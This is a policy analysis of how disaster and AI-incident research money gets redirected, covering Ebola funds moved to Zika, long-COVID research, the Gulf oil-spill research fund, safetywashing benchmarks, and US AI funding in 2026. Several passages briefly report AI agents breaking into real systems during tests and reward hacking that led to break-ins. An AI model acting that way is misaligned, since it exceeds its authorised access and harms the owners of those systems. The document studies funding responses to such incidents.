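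The method can also show a cut in government spending that didn't happen. Lu and colleagues calculated a government's own spending by subtracting aid from its total health spending. Suppose a government spends $100 million of its own, and donors report giving it $10 million when only $7 million reaches its budget. Total spending is $107 million. Subtracting the reported $10 million leaves $97 million, which is $3 million less than the government actually spent.

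An analyst of research budgets could make the same mistake. If a science agency receives $12 million for alignment research but spends only $8 million of it in the first year, subtracting the full grant from the agency's total alignment spending would make its own contribution appear to shrink by $4 million. The aid estimates do not apply to alignment, because most science agencies have little alignment spending of their own to withdraw.

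### A sudden sum in a small field

Myers's price allows a rough estimate of what $12 million a year would do in a small field. At about $330,000 a year each, it would support 36 groups whose work is already close to the topic. At $1.3 million each, it would bring in only nine groups whose work is one standard deviation further away. If only ten nearby groups exist, they would use $3.3 million, and the remaining $8.7 million would bring in six or seven of the more distant ones.

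No agency would pay newcomers four times as much for the same work. Targeted NIH awards were only about 8 per cent larger than open ones in the same area and year. Instead, groups whose work is further from the topic don't apply, or they propose something close to what they already do. The officials who must spend the money then choose between giving larger grants to a few insiders and defining the topic more loosely.

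The effects faded quickly in Myers's data, so newcomers may also leave the field when the grants end, which is another reason to spread the money over several years. Myers observed that hardly any major funder pays scientists only to change their laboratories' focus, because grants nearly always require new results. Paying scientists a year's salary to learn a new subject, with no papers due, might be cheaper than enlarging every research grant, but he did not test this.

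### How far the results apply to machine learning

Changing research topics is probably easier in some ways in machine learning than in biomedicine. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and much of it is specialised. A researcher who moves from making language models more capable to checking whether they behave as intended can often keep the same computers, software and models. Retraining may take months rather than the years a biologist needs, although none of these studies measured this.

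Habits, reputation and preferences also discourage scientists from changing topics, and cheaper equipment does not remove these obstacles. Hill and colleagues found a penalty for changing topics in nearly every field, so computing probably has at least a small one.

AI company salaries probably make it more expensive to recruit machine learning researchers. The scientists Myers studied were choosing among academic grants, but a machine learning researcher may be choosing between a grant and a job at an AI company. Myers's fourfold ratio does not account for that choice, and a funder that matched company pay could support fewer people with the same money. For some projects, access to large amounts of computing may matter as much as pay.

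The short distance between subjects also has a drawback. If a capabilities researcher can take up alignment in a few months, they can leave it as quickly, and they can relabel an existing project as alignment research with very little rewriting. The usual measures would have trouble detecting this, and could miss even a real change of subject, because papers on alignment and on capabilities cite many of the same conferences and use much of the same vocabulary.

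## Cases from other disasters in which money moved or stayed

The use of incident money depends on the rules attached to it as well as on how readily scientists change subject. Three programmes that followed disasters had very different rules. Officials moved part of the American emergency money for Ebola to another disease. The money for long COVID stayed with that condition, but many patients thought NIH was spending it on the wrong kind of research. BP's fund for research on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill had the tightest rules and stayed close to its purpose.

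### Ebola money for Zika

In December 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Congress appropriated $5.4 billion in emergency money. About $490 million of it, or 9 per cent, was for research at NIAID, BARDA and the Pentagon, according to the account-by-account figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Zika Response Funding*. Most of the rest was for relief in West Africa, disease control abroad, and preparations by American hospitals and health departments.

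By early 2016 the Ebola epidemic had subsided, and Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects, was spreading through the Americas. On 22 February President Obama asked Congress for $1.89 billion to fight Zika. The Washington Times (2016) reported that Harold Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, had already told the White House to look first at the Ebola money, of which about $2.7 billion was unused.

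That figure covered money that agencies had not yet committed, and much of it belonged to programmes designed to run until 2019. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for example, had yet to commit $525 million of the $597 million it had for helping other countries detect and contain outbreaks. Agencies had already committed most of the research money. BARDA had less than $4 million left of its $157 million, and by the middle of the year NIAID had $13.5 million left of its $238 million. Taking the remaining balances would therefore do little harm to Ebola research, though it could harm preparations for the next outbreak.

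Congress did not act on the request, and on 6 April the administration announced that it would redirect $589 million, including $510 million of Ebola money. The White House (2016) called this a temporary measure and asked Congress to replenish the Ebola accounts. Health officials had warned a few days earlier that taking Ebola funds would weaken the response to both Ebola and Zika, according to CIDRAP's *White House to shift Ebola funds for Zika response*. Guinea and Liberia had 12 Ebola cases at the time, and health workers there were monitoring about 1,000 people who might have caught the virus.

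#### The legal authority

The administration's legal authority was clearer for some of the money than for the rest. The Congressional Research Service thought that the health department might not need a new law, because its appropriations covered Ebola and other infectious diseases. But the paragraphs for NIAID and the department's emergency fund in the *Consolidated and Further Continuing Appropriations Act, 2015* name only Ebola, so the wider wording cannot have come from them. Section 604 of the same law let the department move Ebola money among CDC, NIH and its preparedness office, with ten days' notice to the appropriations committees, but only for the purposes Congress had already specified, so the department could not use it to redirect the money to another disease.

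The administration's authority to move the foreign aid money was more doubtful. Congress had given much of it to the State Department and the aid agency USAID specifically for the Ebola outbreak, and in February the White House had asked for explicit permission to spend it on Zika. The administration went ahead without that permission. It relied on section 7058(c) of the 2015 foreign aid appropriations, according to State Department documents cited in GAO's *Emergency Assistance for Zika* (2019), an audit for Congress.

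#### A probable swap

USAID told Congress on 8 April that it would take $295 million from an economic support account for Ebola. It would spend $137 million on its own Zika work and give CDC $158 million, of which $78 million was for Zika abroad and $80 million for Ebola. The $80 million therefore appears to have stayed with its original purpose.

But the health department reported that $374 million of the $589 million went to Zika work inside the United States. The $215 million for Zika work abroad accounts for the rest, leaving nothing for Ebola. Most likely, CDC used USAID's $80 million for Ebola work it would otherwise have paid for itself, and freed the same amount of its own Ebola money for Zika work at home. If so, the money was fungible in practice, and the swap would have let officials get around the limits on foreign aid money.

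#### What Congress replaced

In August the health department moved another $81 million into vaccine development, taking $34 million from other NIH accounts and $47 million from agencies responsible for children and families, Medicare and Medicaid, and mental health. The transfers displaced other spending, though on a small scale. *The Status of Funding for Zika*, by the health policy organisation KFF, puts the total that the administration drew from existing budgets at almost $700 million.

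Congress finally approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, seven months after the request.

| The money in 2016 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Ebola money not yet committed, 1 January | 2,770 |
| Ebola money redirected in April | 510 |
| Other money redirected in April | 79 |
| Money redirected in August | 81 |
| New Zika appropriation, September | 1,108 |
| Part of it for restoring state preparedness grants | 44 |
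| Part of it for restoring Ebola accounts | 0 |
| Unspent Ebola aid that Congress cancelled, September | 117 |

The administration had asked for authority to repay any account it had drawn on. Congress let CDC restore the $44 million it had taken from grants that help states prepare for emergencies, but gave no such authority for the other health accounts, the State Department or USAID, so those transfers became permanent. It also cancelled $117 million of unspent Ebola aid, although the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether this was meant to offset the cost of Zika. Together, the transfer and the cancellation took $627 million from the Ebola accounts, or 12 per cent of the original appropriation.

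#### Whether the transfer was a loss

Moving the $510 million was diversion in the ordinary sense, since Congress had provided it for Ebola. But it was less than a tenth of the Ebola appropriation, and officials announced the move. Some of the money might never have reached Ebola work anyway, because USAID took its $295 million from an account that would expire on 30 September 2016, and any money not committed by then would have lapsed.

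The transfer also increased the share that went to research. Of the $589 million transferred, NIH received $47 million for a Zika vaccine, and BARDA received $85 million for vaccines, treatments and ways to protect the blood supply. Together these made up 22 per cent of the transfer, compared with 9 per cent of the original Ebola money. NIH began testing a Zika vaccine in people by early August, eight weeks before the new appropriation became law.

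Critics of the transfer objected that it left less money for the next Ebola outbreak. Shaun Donovan, the budget director, called having to choose between the two diseases "unacceptable", according to Government Executive's *Zika Emergency Funding Can’t Wait, White House Tells Congress* (2016). The Associated Press (2016) reported that Representative Nita Lowey, the senior Democrat on the appropriations committee, blamed Republicans for forcing the choice, while Rogers and other Republicans praised the move. The two sides disagreed more about whether an unspent balance is spare money or a reserve than about Zika's urgency. Such a balance is partly a reserve when the disease it was meant for can return without warning.

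The new Zika money had a broader purpose than the Ebola money. Congress also let agencies spend it on other diseases spread by insects and ticks, and according to *Riding the Wave*, some of it funded five new regional centres for such diseases. In May, the House passed a bill that would have limited NIH to Zika vaccines and made the money expire on 30 September 2016, little more than four months later. That would have prevented spending on other diseases, but a vaccine programme could hardly have finished its trials by then.

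Outsiders had trouble tracing the money. The Congressional Research Service relied largely on two letters from the health secretary to learn how agencies had used the redirected funds. GAO found that USAID had not tracked its Zika spending by country. *A systematic examination of international funding flows for Ebola virus and Zika* found that totals for worldwide Zika spending ranged from $154 million to $1.9 billion, depending on the source. That range was too wide for anyone to calculate a reliable share for research.

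### RECOVER and the wait for treatment trials

In December 2020 Congress gave NIH $1.15 billion over four years for research and clinical trials on the long-term effects of COVID-19. NIH used it to create RECOVER (Researching COVID to Enhance Recovery). Congress did not specify how much should go to trials, so NIH decided.

NIH put most of the money into observational research, in which scientists follow patients without assigning them a treatment. In September 2021 it awarded nearly $470 million, or 41 per cent of the $1.15 billion, to build a national group of volunteers, with New York University's medical centre in the lead. RECOVER also paid for studies of medical records and of tissue from people who had died.

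Patients and some researchers thought treatments should have come sooner. In April 2023 the news organisations STAT and MuckRock reported that RECOVER had not yet enrolled any patients in a treatment trial. NIH announced the start of its first trials at the end of July, 31 months after Congress provided the money. One tested a longer course of the antiviral drug Paxlovid. Critics also objected to the choice of treatments, which included computer-based brain training. Patients worried especially about plans to test exercise, because exertion can make some people with long COVID much worse.

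NIH replied that researchers needed to know what long COVID was before they could test treatments for it properly. People with the condition report dozens of symptoms, and a trial that mixes several illnesses under one name can miss a drug that works for only one of them. In May 2023 RECOVER researchers published a study of nearly 10,000 adults that identified 12 symptoms as the best indicators of long COVID. On exercise, NIH said it would offer a separate programme to teach people who became worse after exertion how to pace their activity.

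This reply is a better argument for running a large observational study than for running it before drug trials. Doctors were already trying existing drugs on patients, and NIH could have tested a few of them while the larger study was recruiting. Small early trials would have risked testing the wrong drugs on the wrong patients, but they could also have shown whether the body's response to a drug helped distinguish forms of the illness. Which approach was better depends largely on how many plausible treatments there were in 2021, and specialists disagreed about that.

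In February 2024 NIH committed another $515 million over four years, partly for more trials. Observational studies and trials both fell within the purpose Congress had set, so none of this money was diverted from long COVID. The dispute was over the balance between them, which a budget analyst would have missed by checking only whether grants concerned long COVID.

### The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative

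The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP, which was leasing the rig, promised in May to provide $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill's effects.

A dispute soon arose over who would choose the projects. BP planned to have a panel of scientists choose them, and it gave about $25 million to three research groups in Louisiana, Florida and Mississippi so that work could begin quickly. In June the White House asked BP to consult the governors of the Gulf states, who wanted institutions in their region to lead. Some scientists feared that politicians would choose projects by location, and others distrusted research under BP's control. Meanwhile, oil was breaking down and sinking, and researchers were losing the chance to measure it.

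BP settled the matter in March 2011 through an agreement with the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five Gulf states. The agreement created a board of 20 scientists, half chosen by BP and half by the alliance. Rita Colwell, a microbiologist and former director of the National Science Foundation, chaired it. The board chose projects after peer review. Researchers could publish without BP's approval and had to make their data public.

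The agreement fixed five themes for the research:

- how currents and storms spread oil and dispersants, the chemicals that break oil into droplets
- how oil and dispersants change chemically and how microbes degrade them
- their effects on marine and coastal life, and how ecosystems recover
- technology for detecting, containing and cleaning up spills
- effects on human health and communities

In August 2011 the board awarded $112.5 million over three years to eight research consortia. All eight lead institutions were in Gulf states, so the governors got much of what they wanted, although their appointees shared the decisions with BP's appointees.

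How much of the work addressed the spill depends on what counts as addressing it. In 2012 a consortium led by the University of Miami released about 300 floating instruments to track surface currents in the Gulf. By then the well had been sealed for two years, and the currents carry plankton and rubbish as well as oil. A count limited to research on the oil from 2010 would exclude the experiment. But it clearly belonged to the first theme, and the results could help responders predict where oil from another spill would go.

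The themes made it hard to fund ocean science with no connection to oil, but they allowed general research that also helped to explain spills. The programme's mission included "related stressors" as well as petroleum pollution. The percentage of work that concerned the spill therefore depends on how one classifies studies of currents, microbes and healthy marshes. Because the programme published its projects, a critic could choose a rule for classifying them and calculate the percentage, which is much harder with the redirected Ebola money.

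### Which rules made the difference

| | Ebola money | RECOVER | Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Ebola, with broader wording for some accounts | Research and trials on the long-term effects of COVID-19 | Five themes on oil spills |
| Who chose the work | Federal agencies | NIH and the institutions it appointed to lead | A board of 20 scientists |
| Time limit | September 2016 or 2019 for most accounts | Four years, later extended with new money | Ten years |
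| Where the money went | Mostly Ebola, with $510 million to Zika | Long COVID, mainly observational studies | Oil spills and related ocean science |
| Rule that best explains this | Authority to redirect unspent money | No required share for trials | Fixed themes and an independent board |

Three cases can show how a rule works but not how often money moves after a disaster. These three were prominent enough for journalists, auditors or scientists to examine, and money may have been handled differently in less prominent programmes. The cases also differed in hazard, size and funder, so comparing the oil fund with the Ebola money cannot isolate the effect of an independent board.

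A narrow written purpose made diversion easier to detect in BioShield's accounts, but such a purpose makes it harder to respond when the hazard changes. If the Ebola money had been as tightly restricted as BP's, NIH would have had to fund its first Zika vaccine trial from another source or wait until the autumn. A purpose can also name the hazard precisely but omit the result the public expects, as RECOVER's did. If Congress had reserved 30 per cent of the $1.15 billion for trials, for example, or $345 million, NIH would have had a reason to start them sooner, but also to test weak candidates to meet the quota.

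The oil fund's independent board kept both BP and the governors from awarding grants on their own. But the board was slow to set up, and the first large awards came fifteen months after BP's promise, when some of the evidence had already disappeared from the water. BP's quick grants in 2010 reduced this loss, but BP made them before the board existed to supervise them. A standing board, appointed before any disaster, would avoid this trade-off between speed and supervision, but it would need funding even in years without disasters.

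A short time limit can push money out of its field, as happened with the expiring USAID account in 2016. A ten-year limit gave universities in the Gulf states time to train students and repeat measurements. But a long limit ties up money after the need has passed, and even after a ten-year programme, researchers have to look for new support.

Public project lists cost little and leave managers free to change direction. They do not stop diversion, but they let outsiders see it. Outsiders often could not see it in the broad accounts of dual-purpose biodefense programmes. To reveal diversion, a list has to include both the large awards that lead institutions receive and the smaller ones they pass on to others.

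Of these rules, authority to transfer money helps most in a new emergency, but it also does the most damage to the money's original purpose. A duty to repay would reduce that damage. The Senate's bill in May would have let CDC recover up to $88 million, twice what the final law allowed. But even full permission to recover the money, which the White House wanted, would have let each agency choose between spending its new money on Zika and rebuilding its Ebola reserve. Only a requirement to repay, with money set aside for it, would have protected the reserve, and Congress would then have had to find another $510 million or accept a smaller response to Zika.

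## Tests for telling alignment research from security and capabilities work

As with the oil spill research, the share of AI money that counts as diverted depends on which projects count as alignment research, and reasonable people would classify them differently. An analyst can classify a project by reading its proposal, measuring what the work improves, or comparing it with a list of priorities that experts have agreed on.

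### Reading the proposals

Auditors have tried the first approach in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a billionth of a metre. Particles this small can enter cells, and some may be toxic, so the American government reported how much of its nanotechnology research dealt with risks to health, safety and the environment. For fiscal 2006 the figure was $37.7 million, or 3 per cent of the $1.3 billion total.

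GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit requested by several senators, covered the 119 projects that five agencies had reported as risk research. The auditors read abstracts, grant applications and other documents to decide whether each project's primary purpose was to study the risks of nanotechnology. They discussed doubtful cases with the relevant agency and changed their classification if the agency could support its own.

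| Agency | Projects reported | Not mainly about risk | Money reported ($ million) | Not mainly about risk ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 66 | 20 | 21.1 | 6.4 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 23 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| National Institutes of Health | 18 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 10 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
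| Total | 119 | 22 | 37.0 | 6.5 |

Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to deal with other hazards. They developed water filters, ways to clean contaminated soil, and sensors for toxic gas in workplaces. The health department described the mistake as counting "applications" as "implications". AI research has the same two kinds of project. Using a model to find security holes in a bank's software is an application of AI, whereas studying whether an AI agent would break into the bank is research on its implications.

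GAO attributed the errors mainly to the reporting categories. Until fiscal 2004, agencies could list such projects under "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement". A new scheme dropped that heading, and programme managers moved the projects to the closest remaining one. Relabelling of this kind can happen without anyone seeking an advantage. The White House budget office was unlikely to notice because it reviewed totals, not individual projects.

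The official figure also left out relevant work. The Food and Drug Administration had paid for 15 studies of nanomaterials in the products it regulates, including sunscreens, but the total excluded them because the agency had no research budget. Drug delivery research at the National Institutes of Health showed how nanomaterials behave in the body, but the agency reported it elsewhere because the research was mainly medical. An audit of AI grants that started from those labelled "alignment" would miss relevant work in the same way.

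The White House science office generally accepted the findings but said the count was open to "reasonable, different interpretations". It doubted that more detailed instructions to agencies would improve coordination. Four years later, GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) reported that agencies still lacked such instructions. Reported spending on risk research had grown from about $38 million in fiscal 2006 to $90 million in fiscal 2010. The auditors could not tell whether risk was the main subject of 18 per cent of the 2010 projects they reviewed. The 22 projects from 2006 had made up the same share of that year's total, although the auditors had been more definite about those.

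Correct labels do not guarantee that money goes where it is most needed. GAO sorted the 97 projects that passed its review by subject:

| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Human health | 43 |
| The environment | 25 |
| Managing risks | 13 |
| Measurement methods | 11 |
| Exposure | 5 |

A group of federal agencies had ranked the research needs within most of these subjects. Only three of the 25 environmental projects addressed the highest-ranked need, while 11 addressed the fourth-ranked. A count of AI safety grants would need the same breakdown, because an agency could spend a whole budget on genuine alignment research and still neglect the type of failure that caused the incident.

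The main weakness of this approach is that a proposal describes intentions, in words the applicant chose to win the money. An auditor can spot a water filter in a list of toxicity studies, but will find it harder to judge a machine learning project when the applicants sincerely expect a more accurate model to be safer.

### Measuring what the work improves

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that ignores intentions. The paper defines "safetywashing" as presenting a gain in general ability as progress on safety. The sources it names include grant applications, corporate publicity, and the habit of treating anything from a safety team as safety research.

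Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable in general, a company can improve its score just by training a larger model. To look for this pattern, the researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

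They then calculated the first principal component, which is the set of weights that best separates the models from one another. Multiplying each of a model's scores by the weight *v* for that test and adding up the results gives its capability score:

Capability score of model *i* = Σ *B*(*i*, *j*) × *v*(*j*)

The sum runs over the 12 tests *j*. This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results.

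The last step compares two rankings of the models, one by capability score and one by a safety benchmark. Spearman's correlation measures how well the rankings agree. For *n* models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. A result of 100 per cent would mean identical rankings, and −100 per cent would mean exactly opposite ones.

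Ren and colleagues called anything below 40 per cent a low correlation. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. In these examples, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
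| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | It avoids social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG attacks | It resists computer-generated text designed to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinions | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | It lacks knowledge that would help an attacker | −86.0% |

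About half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, partly because the score also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, which only compares confidence with how often the model is right, had a correlation of 20.1 per cent. The same calibration project could therefore look like capabilities research under the Brier score and safety research under the other measure.

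Companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training, so safety scores could rise with capability even if capability did not cause the improvement. The results for base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, partly answer this concern. Their correlation was still 69.7 per cent for TruthfulQA and 64.2 per cent for MT-Bench.

A comparison across models also cannot show what a particular project achieved. If researchers make a model better calibrated without making it more accurate, they have made it safer, even if they report the result as a Brier score. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can solve this problem, but they think researchers and companies tend to abandon such norms. One of their examples is BBQ, a bias test whose designers included unambiguous questions only for comparison with the ambiguous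 ones. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety measure.

If a safety benchmark has a strong negative correlation with capability, a team could raise its safety score by making a model worse at everything. The cybersecurity part of WMDP correlates with capability as strongly as ETHICS does, but negatively. An agency paying to remove dangerous knowledge would therefore also have to check that the model kept its other abilities.

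The figures describe older models such as Llama-3 and Falcon, and correlations change as models improve. ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard to classify, may once have measured something separate from general skill at recognising images, but by 2024 its correlation with that skill was 97.9 per cent. An agency classifying grants in 2026 would need to repeat the calculation with current models.

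### Comparing projects with an expert agenda

An agency could instead let specialists decide what belongs to the field. In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. They came from universities, AI companies, governments and civil society. Their agenda has four parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and helping society withstand failures and misuse. The last became a separate part that year because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

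Many of the priorities are security work, including AI tools that help defenders find and repair software flaws, harder tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and ways to monitor groups of agents and trace their actions. The tools that House Republicans proposed in November for managing agents on government networks would easily fit these priorities.

If a legislature voted money for "AI safety" and the agency used this agenda to define the phrase, spending on such tools would be within the law's purpose. It would not be if the law said "alignment research", because repairing a hospital's software, however useful, does not make an AI system behave as intended.

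An agenda that predates the awards has an advantage, because officials cannot adjust it to fit the grants they have made. It is less useful for judging proportions, because its contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. It cannot be used to decide, for example, whether an agency is wrong to spend nine-tenths of its money on cyber defence. Some contributors also worked for organisations that could benefit from a broad definition.

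The agenda is meant to cover only research that makes AI more trustworthy, not merely more powerful. It lists scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise stronger ones, as a priority, but warns of safetywashing in this area because the same methods could help developers build systems that nobody can monitor. Ren and colleagues were more critical, concluding that many of the methods were repackaged ways to make models more capable. They found that two benchmarks researchers use in this work, QuALITY and GPQA, had correlations with capability of 88.8 and 77.7 per cent.

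### Four projects under the three tests

Suppose an agency divides $12 million of incident money equally among four projects:

- **Human feedback.** People choose the better of two answers from a model, and the researchers train the model to give more answers of the kind people choose.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers look inside a model for patterns that appear when it gives an answer it has grounds to think false.
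- **Cyber evaluation.** Researchers set up practice networks and measure how far a model gets in breaking into them.
- **Fake images.** Researchers build a classifier that detects AI-generated photographs of real people.

The law's wording matters most when an auditor reads the proposals, so the table shows the result for two possible purposes. The correlations come from the closest benchmark that Ren and colleagues tested.

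| Project | Proposal: is it alignment research? | Proposal: is it mainly about risks from AI? | Correlation with capability | On the 2026 agenda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Yes | Doubtful | High (78.7%, MT-Bench) | Yes |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Cyber evaluation | No | Yes | Negative (−86.0%, WMDP) | Yes |
| Fake images | No | Yes | Not tested | Yes |

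Projects that train models on human feedback cause the most disagreement. Such a project tries to make a model do what its users want, which is alignment by the usual definition, but its aim may be a more helpful assistant. Judged by MT-Bench scores, it would count as capabilities research. If the researchers used the same technique to stop the model from flattering its users, the project would be judged on sycophancy benchmarks, where more capable models did worse, and it would look like safety research. An auditor therefore has to know what result the team is trying to improve as well as which method it is using.

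Ren and colleagues did not test whether interpretability mainly improves safety, because research on transparency had no well-established benchmarks. It otherwise looks like the simplest case, since inspecting a model is a way to check whether it behaves as intended. The agenda includes interpretability despite doubts that it works better in practice than simpler methods. An agency that required a low measured correlation before making a grant would exclude this field for lack of a test.

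The cyber evaluation measures what a model can do, not whether it does what people intend, so it belongs to AI security. The WMDP figure supports treating dangerous cyber knowledge separately from ordinary progress, but it applies to what models know, not to the value of a new evaluation. Developers could also use the practice networks to train models to attack better. The project would move closer to alignment if the researchers also recorded whether the model stayed within the limits of the exercise. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into real systems during tests of this kind, so a project that recorded this would have a strong claim to money released in response to those incidents.

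Like the nanotechnology sensors, the fake-image classifier uses a technology to detect a hazard. AI produced this hazard, however, whereas nanotechnology had not produced the toxic gas. The project therefore counts as work on the risks of AI, but it does not change how the model that made the images behaves. The agenda includes such classifiers but identifies standardisation and adoption as the largest barrier to their use, so a grant for one more classifier could fall within the agenda and still achieve little.

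At $3 million per project, the amount diverted depends on the test, even when nobody is mistaken about where the money went. If the law said "alignment research" and the auditor read the proposals, the agency diverted $6 million. If the law said "AI safety", the auditor would question at most the $3 million human feedback grant. An analyst using the correlations would also reject that grant, but would accept the cyber evaluation and have no result for the other $6 million. Judged by the agenda, the agency diverted nothing.

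### Research that companies might fund anyway

The argument about human feedback stems from a disagreement over research that also improves commercial products. One side thinks the research's usefulness to companies should not count against it. A model that misunderstands its instructions can delete the wrong files or send private data to a stranger, and training it to understand them better reduces that risk. Ren and colleagues themselves accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Worries about reliability and security also discourage businesses from using AI agents, so the same project may make an agent both safer and easier to sell.

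The other side replies that this makes public money unnecessary, because a company that can sell the improvement has a reason to pay for the research. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that when a safety property improves as models grow, ordinary development will probably deliver much of the improvement, so safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse. They also point out that the same growth in ability makes models more useful to attackers, so fewer accidents need not mean less risk overall.

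The high correlations support the argument from scale less than they appear to, because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks. If each larger model were slightly more truthful than the last, the correlation would be 100 per cent, even if the best model still made far too many false statements. Whether scale alone will solve a problem depends on how fast the score rises and what level is safe enough.

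Companies may also neglect work that would benefit them. Reward hacking makes products worse as well as causing break-ins, so OpenAI already had a commercial reason to prevent it before July 2026. The Singapore agenda concluded that developers could have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, but that market incentives had not been enough to make them do so. This is a reason for governments to act, but it supports paying for inspections or enforcing standards at least as much as paying for new research.

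Both sides could be right about the same project, because human feedback could reduce risk even if a company would have paid for it without the grant. To combine the two considerations, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a company would have funded the human feedback project anyway, and a 20 per cent chance that one would have funded an interpretability project. On average, a $3 million grant then adds $0.6 million of human feedback research or $2.4 million of interpretability research. Human feedback would be the better use of the money only if it reduced risk more than four times as much per dollar of research.

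Applicants have a reason to claim that no company would pay for their research, but an agency could check whether companies were already publishing similar work or advertising its results before the incident. This check would miss work that companies keep secret. Even where companies already do similar work, a university project might add something by publishing methods that smaller developers could use.

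## Government money after AI incidents

Analysts need grants to classify before they can apply any test, and five months after the break-ins of July 2026 Congress had not passed a budget that could pay for new ones. By 30 November none of the 12 annual spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The House had passed three and the Senate none. Officials and legislators had nevertheless put forward many large figures for AI and cybersecurity, some within days of the incidents.

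### The main sums and their dates

The "testing centre" in the table is the small Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It was called CAISI for most of 2026 and CAISSI by November. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends federal civilian networks and helps hospitals, utilities and local governments defend theirs.

| Date | Amount | Recipient and purpose | Legal status in early December 2026 | Older than the July incidents? |
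|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Up to $10 million | Testing centre, for testing and standards | Appropriated for fiscal 2026 | Yes, the same sum as in the two previous years |
| By April | A cut of about $385 million | CISA | White House request for fiscal 2027 | Yes |
| Early June | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Testing centre | Draft bill | Yes |
| June | A cut of roughly 10% | CISA | House committee's spending bill | Yes |
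| 25 June | $20 million a year | Testing centre | Authorization approved in committee, not law | Yes |
| 22 July | About $100 million a year | Testing centre | Obernolte's estimate of what it needs | Yes, he had proposed the sum in June |
| 22 July | $5 billion | Science agencies, for using AI in research | Pledge, drawn from agencies' budgets | Yes, as a programme without a budget |
| Fiscal 2027 request | $46 billion | Pentagon, for government-owned AI infrastructure | Request for a separate budget bill | Probably |
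| 12 November | About $2.68 billion | CISA, including at least $5 million for AI-enabled security tests | Senate committee's draft | The agency is older, the proposed increase is not |

Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, connects the White House's $5 billion pledge to the Genesis Mission, a plan for American dominance in AI that the White House had announced the previous November without a defined budget. The pledge did come the day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, described it at the same House hearing where Representative Obernolte cited the breach as a reason to support the testing centre. The money is for research awards, datasets and facilities that bring AI into scientific work. Under the distinction GAO's auditors drew between applications of nanotechnology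 and studies of its risks, nearly all of it would count as applications.

It was also unclear whether the $5 billion was new money. It was to come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. Other sciences may therefore lose what AI gains, a displacement that no incident prompted. Legislators at the hearing also asked about nearly $1 billion in grants that the National Science Foundation was holding up.

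According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the $46 billion the Pentagon requested is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary defence bill. MeriTalk lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the items that would move, but doesn't mention AI infrastructure. Even if Congress approved the whole $46 billion, it would pay for computing facilities that the Pentagon wanted for its own reasons, so an official who later described them as a response to rogue agents would be relabelling them.

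### The testing centre's $10 million

Few people in Washington seem to have opposed giving the testing centre more money, but its funding was still $10 million in November. Kratsios told the July hearing that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had said in June that she would have supported $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

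The agreement behind the fiscal 2026 budget gave the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million for expanding the work through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million and still follow the agreement's instructions.

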